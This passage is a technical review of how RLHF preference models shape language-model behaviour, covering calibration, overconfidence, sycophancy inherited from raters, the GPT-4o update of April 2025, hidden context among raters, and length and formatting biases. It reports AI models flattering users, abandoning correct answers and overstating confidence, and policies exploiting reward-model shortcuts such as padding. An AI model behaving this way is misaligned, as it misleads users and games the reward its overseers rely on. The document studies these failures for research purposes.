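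*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) tested preference models on RewardBench 2, where a model has to pick the best of four answers. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate. The correlation was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions. The researchers suggest that in the last two a small slip can make an answer completely wrong, so confidence is a poorer guide to correctness.

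Comparisons in these benchmarks have one answer marked as the winner, so they can test whether a preference model's confidence matches its accuracy, but not whether 73 people in 100 prefer an answer when the model predicts 73%. *CHARM* (2025) comes closer to testing this by comparing the win rates implied by a preference model's scores with those expected from language models' Elo ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where the public votes between answers. The preference model overvalued some language models' answers relative to those votes.

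Good calibration on average can also hide a bias. A preference model might predict 73% for a set of pairs, and in half of them favour a flattering answer over a plainer one. If raters choose the model's favourite in 60% of those pairs and 86% of the others, the overall share is 73% and the point falls exactly on the diagonal. Thies and colleagues make the same argument with weather forecasts, where errors in two groups of days can cancel. A researcher would have to draw separate curves for the two groups of pairs to find the flattery bias.

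The calibration error has another weakness as a guide to the policy's behaviour, because it measures errors in probability while the policy responds to errors in score. Moving a prediction from 50% to 51% requires a score change of 0.04 points and moving it from 98% to 99% requires 0.70, but both count as one percentage point of calibration error. At $\beta = 0.1$, the smaller change multiplies the policy's odds of giving one answer over the other by about 1.5, and the larger one multiplies them by more than 1,000. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) recommends comparing answers that are fairly close in reward for the related reason that its bound on the error in a score difference grows without limit as the probability nears 0 or 1.

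### Unanimous labels and unbounded scores

If every rater prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$, no finite score difference fits the data best. The loss at a difference of $d$ is $\ln(1 + e^{-d})$, which is 0.127 for $d = 2$, 0.0067 for $d = 5$ and 0.00005 for $d = 10$. It keeps falling and never reaches zero, so training can always reduce it by pushing the scores further apart. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) points out that with an infinite difference, the ideal policy gives the losing answer zero probability however strong the KL penalty is.

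People in general are probably rarely unanimous, but small samples of raters often are. Suppose 80% of people prefer $a$, which corresponds to a difference of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ points. Three raters will all choose $a$ about 51% of the time, and a single rater is unanimous by definition. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, expect practical datasets to have one label per pair, or at most a few. Most pairs would therefore get an infinite score difference if each were fitted separately.

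Scores stay finite because the network doesn't fit each pair separately. Liu and colleagues explain that if developers trained only the last layer, the fit would be a logistic regression on the differences between the network's internal summaries of the answers. When raters disagree about similar pairs, such a regression usually has a finite best solution. But if some set of weights puts every training pair in the right order, doubling all the weights lowers the loss, however large they already are. A network with billions of weights can come close to ordering every pair correctly if training goes on long enough.

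Developers stop training well before that point. Bai and colleagues typically trained for a single pass through the data. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe that preference models are underfitted in practice, and argue that this underfitting is crucial to keeping the final policy near its starting point. Training a preference model for longer may therefore fit the comparisons better but produce a worse policy.

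Other approaches change the loss or the labels. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) adds a loss term that limits the growth of score differences as predictions approach 100%. When several people have rated each pair, developers can train on the share who chose each answer. If three raters in four prefer $a$, the best score difference is $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$ points, but a majority vote would label the pair as if all four preferred $a$. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compares the two kinds of label on four public datasets with roughly 8,000 to 40,000 pairs. But shares only help when the raters disagree, and panels of three are often unanimous.

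### The scale of the scores

Training that pushes scores apart can stretch the whole scale without changing any ranking. The ideal policy depends on the scores only through $r/\beta$, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$. *IncentRL* (2026) notes that, for a related objective, multiplying the rewards and $\beta$ by the same constant leaves the best policies unchanged, so $\beta = 1$ has no universal meaning.

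In the earlier two-answer example with an error of 1.5, doubling the scores from 1 and 1.5 to 2 and 3 leaves the ranking unchanged but raises the flattering answer's share at $\beta = 1$ from 29% to 40%. With an error of only 0.5, the correct answer ranks first, and doubling the scores cuts the flattering answer's share from 13% to 8%. A stretched scale therefore makes the policy follow the preference model's ranking more closely than the developer intended, which is harmful where the ranking is wrong.

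Tests that measure only ranking cannot detect this problem. *RewardUQ* uses the standard definition of accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score. Multiplying every score by 2 or by 100 does not change that share. A calibration curve does reveal the problem. If the original scores were calibrated, doubling them raises the predicted agreement to 88% for pairs on which 73% of people agree.

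Dividing every score by one number, fitted on held-out comparisons, can be enough to correct the miscalibration. *WildReward* (2026), which trains preference models on ordinary users' conversations, uses a slightly more general method called Platt scaling. It multiplies the score difference by one fitted constant and adds another before applying the logistic function. The researchers fitted the constants on half of a benchmark and measured a calibration error below 3% on the other half. That figure applies to the rescaled scores, so a policy trained on the raw scores would still be affected by any distortion in their scale.

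Stretching all the scores by the same factor does little harm if developers choose $\beta$ by trying several values, because the search compensates for the stretch. The risk is greater if they copy $\beta$ from someone else's recipe, or retrain the preference model and keep the old value. Best-of-n sampling is unaffected because it uses only the order of the scores.

Tuning $\beta$ cannot fix the problem when only some of the scores are stretched. Suppose a developer adds a helpfulness score to a safety score. Answer $a$ leads by 1.5 points on helpfulness and $b$ leads by 2 on safety, so $b$ wins. If the helpfulness scores double, $a$ wins by a point, even though neither preference model's ranking has changed. The spread of scores can also vary between prompts. *InfAlign* (2024) scored 100 answers to each of ten prompts with a preference model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data, and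 compared each answer's score with its rank. On most prompts the scores departed clearly from the ranks, by amounts that varied between prompts. *InfAlign* calls this miscalibration too, although the Bradley–Terry model doesn't require scores to follow ranks. The variation does suggest that a single $\beta$ can mean strong optimisation on one prompt and weak on another.

### Confidence in the answer itself

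A preference model can also affect how confident the finished system claims to be. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested two language models, Llama3-8B and Tulu-2-7B, before and after preference training. Each model answered multiple-choice questions from the CommonsenseQA dataset and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The ratings were spread out before preference training and mostly near the top of the scale afterwards.

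To find the cause, the researchers added random confidence ratings to answers from RewardBench, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. A preference model called ArmoRM-Llama3-8B consistently scored the same answer higher with a high rating than with a low one, whether the benchmark marks that answer as better or worse. When the worse answer had a high rating and the better one had a low rating, the model chose the worse answer much more often than it had without ratings.

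The researchers then trained Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, on 20,480 prompts. In some runs, a quarter of the single-turn prompts also asked for a confidence rating. The table gives the expected calibration error of the stated confidence, in percentage points, when Llama3-8B answered without writing out its reasoning.

| Training | SciQ | CommonsenseQA | TruthfulQA |
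|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 9.3 | 20.8 | 46.1 |
| Ordinary PPO | 6.8 | 17.3 | 42.5 |
| PPO with confidence prompts | 9.6 | 22.2 | 54.8 |
| Confidence prompts, retrained preference model | 2.7 | 12.1 | 39.9 |
| Confidence prompts, adjusted scores | 3.2 | 4.6 | 34.9 |

Leng and colleagues' results for ordinary PPO are more mixed than their claim that it made calibration worse. For direct answers, calibration error rose on five of six datasets for Mistral-7B but on only two of six for Llama3-8B. Much of the difference comes from accuracy. If a model is overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error, so the error can fall just because the model gets more questions right. By this calculation, stated confidence rose in all twelve cases, always by less than two percentage points from a starting level above 87%.

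The run with confidence prompts is better evidence that the preference model was at fault, because in that run the preference model scored the stated confidence directly. By the same calculation, Llama3-8B's average stated confidence after that run was about 99% or more on all six datasets. On CommonsenseQA, Llama3-8B was right 77% of the time. Its confidence had also become almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. The chance that a correct answer had a higher stated confidence than an incorrect one, with ties counted as half, fell from 59% to 51%, and guessing would give 50%.

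One of the two remedies retrains the preference model. The researchers took answers that raters had chosen or rejected, and added pairs that teach the model to prefer high confidence on a chosen answer and low confidence on a rejected one. The other remedy leaves the preference model alone and changes the reward. It removes the stated confidence from the answer, scores what is left, and computes

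$$r_{\text{adjusted}} = r + 2\,(r - \bar r)\,(c - 0.5),$$

where $\bar r$ is a running average of recent scores and $c$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer one point above the average gains 0.8 points if the policy claims 90% confidence, and an answer one point below loses 0.8.

Both remedies substantially lowered the calibration error without much effect on accuracy or general conversation benchmarks. They did less to make confidence a guide to which answers were correct. On CommonsenseQA, the chance that a correct answer had a higher confidence rating than an incorrect one was 56% with the retrained preference model and 58% with adjusted scores, no better than after ordinary PPO. Much of the calibration improvement on that benchmark therefore came from lower confidence in correct and incorrect answers alike.

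Each remedy also relies on a rough substitute for correctness. A chosen answer may be only the better of two wrong ones. The running average mixes scores from different prompts, and each prompt's scores have an arbitrary offset, so an answer can score above average simply because of its prompt.

Confidence can also mean the probability that a language model assigns to its own answer. Leng and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found preference-trained models overconfident, possibly because training sharpens their output distributions. The formula for the ideal policy predicts some sharpening. Suppose that, on each question in a group, the starting policy gives its most likely answer 60% of the time, and that this answer is right on 60% of the questions. If the preference model scores that answer one point above the only alternative on every question, the ideal policy at $\beta = 0.25$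 gives it 99% of the time, although it is still right on only 60% of the questions.

There is little direct evidence on how much a preference model's own miscalibration contributes to any of this. *RewardUQ* deliberately left out experiments that train a policy, and Thies and colleagues leave the effect of calibration on fine-tuned language models for future work.

### Whether directness deserves a reward

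Raters are right to prefer a plain correct answer to a simple question over one buried in qualifications, but a preference for confidence becomes an error when it extends to wrong answers. A sound scorer would rank a confident correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a confident wrong one last. A scorer that always rewards confidence ranks the two correct answers properly but reverses the two wrong ones. An admission of ignorance should also rank above a confident falsehood. The preference model of Bai and colleagues confidently got this order wrong on three pairs in the same test set, including the question about American elections.

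The right order is not enough, because the gaps decide when the policy should sound sure. Let $G$ be the extra score for stating a correct answer firmly instead of hedging it, and let $L$ be the score lost by stating a wrong answer firmly. A policy that is right with probability $p$ gains from firmness when $pG > (1-p)L$, or

$$p > \frac{L}{G + L}.$$

If $G$ and $L$ are equal, the policy should sound confident whenever it is more likely right than wrong. If the penalty for a confident mistake is nine times the reward for a confident correct answer, sounding confident raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 90%. If the scorer rewards confidence even in wrong answers, $L$ is negative and sounding confident always raises the expected score.

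When the policy states its confidence as a number $c$, the shape of the reward also matters. The adjusted score used by Leng and colleagues changes linearly with $c$, so the policy does best by claiming 100% whenever it expects an above-average score and 0% otherwise. A quadratic penalty, $(1-c)^2$ for a correct answer and $c^2$ for a wrong one, works better. Its expected value is lowest when $c$ equals $p$, the policy's actual chance of being right, so the policy does best by stating $p$.

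But a wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero incurs no penalty, so it scores as well as a correct answer given with certainty. Correctness therefore needs its own reward. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proves a similar point about a method that measures confidence by how far several sampled answers to a question agree. If no two samples agree and only one is correct, every answer gets low confidence, which is appropriate for all but the correct one. The correct answer then gets the lowest reward in the group, and training on calibration alone would make it rarer. The method avoids this by adding one point to the reward for each correct answer.

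## Biases taken over from the people who rate

A preference model can predict its raters' choices almost perfectly and still train a policy to flatter users, because the raters may prefer flattering answers. Calibration tests do not catch this, because they compare the model's predictions with those same raters' choices. Sycophancy is the best-studied example of this problem, though researchers still disagree about how much of it comes from raters.

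### Evidence that raters reward agreement

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) reports sycophancy in all five assistants tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised a text more if the user claimed to have written it, and they often abandoned correct answers when the user doubted them. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. All five assistants had learned from human feedback, so the researchers looked for a cause in the comparison data.

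"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" (Sharma et al., 2023) used GPT-4 to compare the answers in 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these features predicted the raters' choices on held-out pairs 71.3% of the time, about as well as a preference model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors, but no feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Raters also tended to prefer more truthful answers.

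The regression does not separate users who were right from users who were wrong, so some of this preference for agreement may have been good judgement. For a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. They compared a persuasive answer that agreed with the user against two truthful ones, a bare correction and a correction with an explanation.

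The preference model used to train Claude 2 scored the answer that agreed with the misconception above a correction without an explanation for 95% of the misconceptions. It usually scored a correction with an explanation highest, but on the hardest misconceptions it preferred the agreeing answer to the explained correction 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so wounded pride cannot explain their mistakes. They probably couldn't tell which answer was true.

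The test was deliberately hard. The researchers used a preference model from an earlier Claude to select each agreeing answer from 4,096 drafts, so the figures apply to the most polished flattery, and we can infer little from them about ordinary answers.

Optimising against Claude 2's preference model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Best-of-n selection with up to 32 draws made an earlier Claude less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During Claude 2's own reinforcement learning, however, the model became more likely to repeat mistakes about who wrote a poem and to give biased feedback on users' texts. The same preference model picked less sycophantic answers when the researchers put a short exchange before each conversation in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. The preference model could evidently detect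 some of the sycophancy, but its ordinary scores gave truthfulness too little weight.

Newer evidence suggests that raters' preference for agreement is weak on average and varies a lot between datasets. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade how much each answer in three public datasets agreed with the user's claim, and whether the claim was valid. The datasets are HH-RLHF, the Anthropic collection that Sharma and colleagues used; Chatbot Arena, which contains votes from the public; and Community Alignment, which contains choices by annotators in five countries. The last three columns of the table give the share of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed more than the other answer, minus the share in which it agreed less.

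| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Preferred answer agreed less | Difference, all claims | Difference, valid factual claims | Difference, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In the remaining pairs, the two answers agreed with the user equally. Raters for HH-RLHF favoured agreement more when a factual claim was valid than when a moral claim was invalid, which is roughly what a developer would want. Voters on Chatbot Arena did the reverse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that how strongly raters favour agreement depends on who they are and what task they are given. They also point out that when a dataset is full of valid claims, raters could have good reasons to favour agreement,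 but a model trained on their ratings could still learn that agreement itself earns a high score. They did not test this by training models on the data.

Raters favor some kinds of agreement over others. In 1,404 requests for personal advice, *ELEPHANT* (2025) found that preferred answers offered more emotional validation and used less direct language than rejected ones, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

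How often answers in the training data agree with the user may not be enough to predict what a model learns. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a language model that became sycophantic after training directly on comparisons, although the chosen answers agreed with the user slightly less often than the rejected ones (5.93% against 6.41%). Raters also can't be the only source of sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues saw it in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began, and concluded that earlier training probably contributed. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tracks sycophancy through every released checkpoint of three training pipelines. Sycophancy in the base models is hard to measure, because only 15% to 48% of their answers were both coherent and relevant.

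### From raters' choices to a gap in scores

Shapira and colleagues worked out what raters' choices must look like for a preference model to favour sycophantic answers. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief. Let $a$ be an answer that agrees with the user and $c$ one that corrects them, each drawn at random from the starting policy's answers of that kind. The raters' bias on the prompt is their average log-odds for agreement:

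$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{a,\,c}\left[\log \frac{P(a \succ c \mid x)}{P(c \succ a \mid x)}\right].$$

Suppose the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters exactly, and the preference model has enough data and capacity to fit them perfectly. Then the score difference $r(x,a) - r(x,c)$ equals the log-odds for every pair. Averaging over the pairs gives

$$\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{correct}} = B(x).$$

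So agreeing answers get the higher average score exactly when $B(x)$ is positive. Under weak optimisation, this gap in average scores determines whether a behaviour spreads.

It is natural to assume that agreeing answers will score higher if raters choose them most of the time, but this is wrong. Suppose 90% of the agreeing answers are tactful and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are grovelling and beat a correction only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons. The log-odds are 0.41 for the tactful answers and −4.60 for the grovelling ones, so the average is

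$$0.9 \times 0.41 + 0.1 \times (-4.60) \approx -0.09,$$

and agreeing answers score slightly lower on average. A few heavy defeats have outweighed many narrow wins.

Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen with any majority short of unanimity, but it is only realistic when the majority is narrow. If 95% of the agreeing answers won 90% of their comparisons, the other 5% would have to win less than about one in a billion billion to make the average negative.

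The negative average in the example implies less sycophancy only if optimisation is very weak, with $\beta$ above about 10. If the starting policy agrees with the user half the time, the ideal policy at $\beta = 1$ agrees 57% of the time, because it moves probability to the tactful answers, which score higher than the corrections.

Weak preferences can have large effects for the same reason. Excluding ties, the HH-RLHF figures in the table give log-odds of about 0.35 for the more agreeable answer. A score gap of that size multiplies the odds of agreement by about 1.4 at $\beta = 1$ and by about 35 at $\beta = 0.1$. This is only a rough guide to the effect of training, since the more agreeable answers in that dataset were often the better ones.

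Real raters do not follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Under the model, if $a$ beats $b$ by 2 to 1 and $b$ beats $c$ by 2 to 1, then $a$ must beat $c$ by 4 to 1. Shapira and colleagues constructed a set of four answers that breaks this rule. The raters' average log-odds favour agreement by 0.32, but the best-fitting scores put the agreeing answers 0.07 points lower on average. The researchers also proved a limit on how far the two quantities can diverge:

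$$\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{correct}} \;\ge\; B(x) - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the average error in the predicted probabilities when an agreeing answer is compared with a correcting one, and all true and predicted probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. If these probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the average error is three percentage points, a positive gap is certain only when $B(x)$ exceeds 0.33, which corresponds to a constant 58% preference for the agreeing answer.

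To see how common such gaps are, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added either a user's wrong suggestion or a challenge to the assistant's first answer. For each prompt, they instructed a language model to write 64 answers that supported the user and 64 that corrected them. Three open preference models, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored the answers. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts, with similar shares for all three models. In the best-of-n test mentioned earlier, which used ordinary answers from a different language model, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreeing answers had the higher average score and fell on the others.

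The best-of-n result follows partly from the experiment's design, because the same preference model measured the gap and chose the answers. But it shows that a gap measured on answers written to specific instructions can predict what happens to another model's ordinary answers. The 30–40% figure is less certain because the two sets of answers came from different instructions and may also differ in tone or length, which the researchers did not control for. Agreement is also not wrong in some prompts, such as one that asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

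No human rated anything in this experiment, so it tests how scores affect behaviour but not whether raters' bias produced the scores. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such bias might arise when raters wrote the prompts themselves, because they are likely to share the misconceptions in them and then prefer answers that repeat those misconceptions. If so, developers could reduce sycophancy by having other people rate the answers. This would not eliminate the problem, since the crowdworkers in Sharma and colleagues' experiment had not written the prompts and still chose some of the agreeing answers.

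### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the GPT-4o update described earlier, users' approval seems to have made a public system more sycophantic. The night before the rollback began, OpenAI tried to limit the harm by changing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation.

OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback for making the model "overly supportive but disingenuous". The second, published on May 2, said that OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including signals for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The changes in the update included the new signal from thumbs ratings, changes to the use of memory, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which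 had been holding sycophancy in check.

A new signal can weaken an old one without changing any of the old signal's scores. Suppose the primary signal puts an honest answer 1 point ahead of a flattering one, and the signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings puts the flattering answer 2 points ahead. If the primary signal has a weight of 0.8 and the thumbs signal 0.2, the honest answer leads by 0.4 points. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points, and stronger optimisation will make flattering answers more common. OpenAI has not published the real weights.

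None of the offline tests that OpenAI used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The company had not asked its expert testers to look for it, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. The trial with users relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it measured much the same approval that the new signal rewarded. If users liked being flattered, flattery would have scored as an improvement in both the training and the trial.

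Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with personality, reliability, deception or hallucination as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials look good. It also planned to let users opt in to early testing, and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction when it collects feedback.

How much the thumbs signal contributed remains unproven. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and wrote that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. Neither account reports an experiment that trained the model with and without the signal while keeping everything else the same. Some independent evidence suggests that thumbs ratings can reward the wrong things. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that Claude users gave favourable ratings to conversations that could disempower them, and warns of the incentives this could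 create if developers trained preference models on such ratings.

Memory is another possible cause of sycophancy. OpenAI had seen memory make it worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested 14 models and found that placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, and by 21 points for GPT-4o Mini. Such a profile changes the model's answers without further training, so a system with memory could become more sycophantic even if its reward signals stayed the same.

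### When raters disagree

Sycophancy is a bias that many raters share. A different problem arises when groups of raters want different things and the preference model has to give each answer a single score. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the preference model's input, such as who the rater is or which instructions they received.

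Their main example is an assistant that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of users have high incomes and gain 1 unit of benefit if an answer leaves the grant out, while the other 20% gain 20 units if the answer mentions it. Everyone chooses the answer that is better for them, so the answer without the grant wins 80% of comparisons and gets a score $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ points higher.

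This score fits the pooled data perfectly. It predicts that 80% of users will choose the answer without the grant, and 80% do. But the prediction is wrong for both groups, since all high-income users choose that answer and no low-income users do. If the starting policy mentions the grant half the time, the optimal policy under this score mentions it 20% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and only 0.4% at $\beta = 0.25$, although mentioning it would benefit users by 3.2 units on average.

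More data would not help, because comparisons show which answer people prefer but not how much it matters to them. If low-income users gained only 2 units from reading about the grant, leaving the grant out would be better on average, yet every user would make the same choices as before. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

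If raters compare all pairs equally often, the scores recover the ranking by Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of beating the alternatives. The name comes from a voting rule under which voters can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their preferences, and raters can do the same. The Borda count also ignores the strength of people's preferences, which has an advantage because a system that catered to whoever felt most strongly could be dangerous. The ranking matches average benefit in one important case, when hidden context acts like random noise that affects every answer in the same way.

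Hidden context can also come from the developers' instructions. Anthropic asked raters to choose the more helpful answer in one part of HH-RLHF and the less harmful one in the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained preference models on each part and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on the helpfulness part scored the harmful answer higher than a safe one 52% of the time, compared with 4% for the model trained on the harmlessness part. The figure for the combined model was 25%, because nothing in its input indicated which instruction should apply.

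As a remedy, the researchers propose a preference model that predicts a range of scores for each answer. The range is wide where raters' choices conflict, so developers can find such conflicts without knowing who rated what. In one version, the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the two combined. In another version, ranking answers by the bottom of their range instead of the middle cut the rate at which the model preferred jailbroken answers from 32% to 13%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

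The Pell Grant example is hypothetical, but real preference models match some groups' opinions better than others. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) used seven open preference models to score the possible answers to 493 questions from American opinion surveys, then converted the scores into percentages and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups. How closely a model matched people overall depended mostly on the model, but the models tended to rank the groups in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. They came closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education. The order was most consistent for income groups (0.91) and showed almost no consistency for US citizenship (0.05).

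Telling the models which group to represent barely helped, and most matched a group better without such a prompt. Results were less consistent in tests of stereotyping, where two of the models tended to score stereotyped statements above their opposites and others showed no clear preference.

These results don't show that the preference models' opinions came from raters. The opinions could also come from the base models, and Elle did not compare them with the views of the people who supplied the training data. The method may also overrate weak models, because a model that gives every option a similar score will look fairly close to any group whose members disagree. Elle collected most of the data in the third quarter of 2024 and did not train any policies on the scores.

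Raters' working conditions might introduce another shared bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that prolonged stress could change what raters prefer, for example if the same workers also label disturbing content. They propose ways to test this but have no results yet. As they note, averaging removes only errors that point in different directions, so it leaves any shared bias in place. If each rater has a 60% chance of choosing the better answer, a majority of five independent raters will choose it 68% of the time. If a shared bias lowers each rater's chance to 40%, the majority will choose it only 32% of the time, and adding raters makes the label less accurate.

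### Whether a faithful preference model has made an error

If raters prefer flattery, a preference model that scores flattery highly is working as trained. Shapira and colleagues take roughly this view, arguing that sycophancy reflects the raters' preferences rather than a failure of the preference model. The distinction matters because more comparisons of the same kind will help if the model fits its raters badly, but will only reproduce the raters' bias more precisely if the raters themselves are biased.

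Developers use the scores in place of the true reward, and predicting raters' choices is only a means to that. A high score for a flattering falsehood is therefore an error, whatever its source. It may also be an error by the raters' own standards, since the crowdworkers who chose false answers in Sharma and colleagues' experiment presumably wanted the true ones and failed to recognise them.

It is also unclear whose preferences a preference model should represent. On invalid moral claims, voters on Chatbot Arena leaned towards agreement and annotators for Community Alignment leaned slightly against it, so no single set of scores can fit both. In the Pell Grant example, no user has the mild preference that the pooled score describes. That preference results from the developers' decision to fit one score to everybody.

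Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for replacing human feedback with explicit rules or supervision by AI models, but an AI judge can favour agreement too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write grading rubrics for desirable qualities such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter model on 20 such rubrics and on 20 that favoured the opposite qualities. Models trained for the desirable qualities agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for the others, and their rate was higher in all 20 pairs. The researchers had picked these qualities because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. When they picked 20 at random, some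 rubrics increased it and others reduced it.

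## Biases learned from features that accompany good answers

A comparison records which answer a rater preferred, but not why. Even if raters judge well, a preference model can learn to favor the wrong features, because good answers often share features that did not make them good, such as greater length or more lists. Training under the Bradley–Terry model raises the scores of answers with any feature that helps predict the winner.

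If the longer answer wins 65% of pairs, a Bradley–Terry model fit on length alone scores it $\ln(0.65/0.35) \approx 0.62$ points higher. Training a policy on that score with a KL penalty coefficient of $\beta = 0.25$ multiplies the odds of the longer answer by $e^{0.62/0.25} \approx 12$, even if the extra text is padding. A policy that wrote the longer answer half the time before training would write it 92% of the time afterward.

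A preference model can learn to favour longer answers even if the raters don't care about length. If raters pick the better answer 90% of the time, and the better answer is the longer one in 69% of pairs, the longer answer wins $0.69 \times 0.9 + 0.31 \times 0.1 \approx 65\%$ of pairs. A preference model that always recognised the better answer would give length no weight, but the worse it is at judging quality, the more it gains from using length as a shortcut. If it recognises the better answer 75% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to length, the best fit gives the longer answer a bonus of 0.55 points. At 95%, the bonus is still 0.25 points.

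### Length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found this pattern in three datasets. WebGPT contains people's choices between answers to questions, and Stack uses votes on a technical forum. In RLCD, a language model wrote one answer to be good and the other to be bad. The researchers trained a preference model on each dataset, then trained 7-billion-parameter policies against it with PPO. For the win rates in the table, a panel of language models compared each policy's answers with the starting policy's.

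| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs won by the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of score with length, same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of score gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate, PPO on the preference model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, PPO on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
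| Win rate, longest of 8 draws | 48% | 57% | 52% |

On WebGPT, a modest imbalance in the data produced a preference model whose scores closely tracked length. To see what the policy had learned, the researchers grouped answers into 20-token length bins and compared scores within each bin before and after training. On WebGPT, scores at a given length barely rose, so nearly all of the gain came from longer answers. The policy trained on Stack had less room to lengthen its answers because they were already close to the length limit.

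The researchers then replaced the preference model with a formula that rewarded answers for being close to a target length. The resulting policies won about as often as those trained on the preference model. Even if the judges also favour long answers, that can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the longest of eight sampled answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time, while the policy trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty ruled out repetitive padding, so the policy had to reach the target length with more descriptive text.

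They also tracked the difference between the two answers' scores in each training pair as the preference model learned. For most pairs, it stayed near zero. When the model was confident and right, the raters had usually chosen the longer answer. When it was confident and wrong, it had usually scored the longer answer higher although the raters chose the shorter one. The model seems to have learned to rely on length from a small set of easy pairs.

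Balancing the data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones removed the correlation on WebGPT and Stack, but only lowered it from 0.67 to 0.62 on RLCD. The WebGPT preference model's accuracy fell from 61.5% of pairs to 52.6%. Balancing also shrank the dataset, which may explain part of the drop, but the result suggests the original model had learned little besides length.

### Formatting

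Preference models can also learn to favor bold text and lists because these often accompany good answers. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) removed one kind of formatting from answers that contained it, producing 200 pairs for each kind with otherwise identical text. FsfairX-Llama-3-8B, a Bradley–Terry preference model, scored the bold version higher in 95.5% of the bold pairs, but scored the emoji version higher in only 15% of the emoji pairs.

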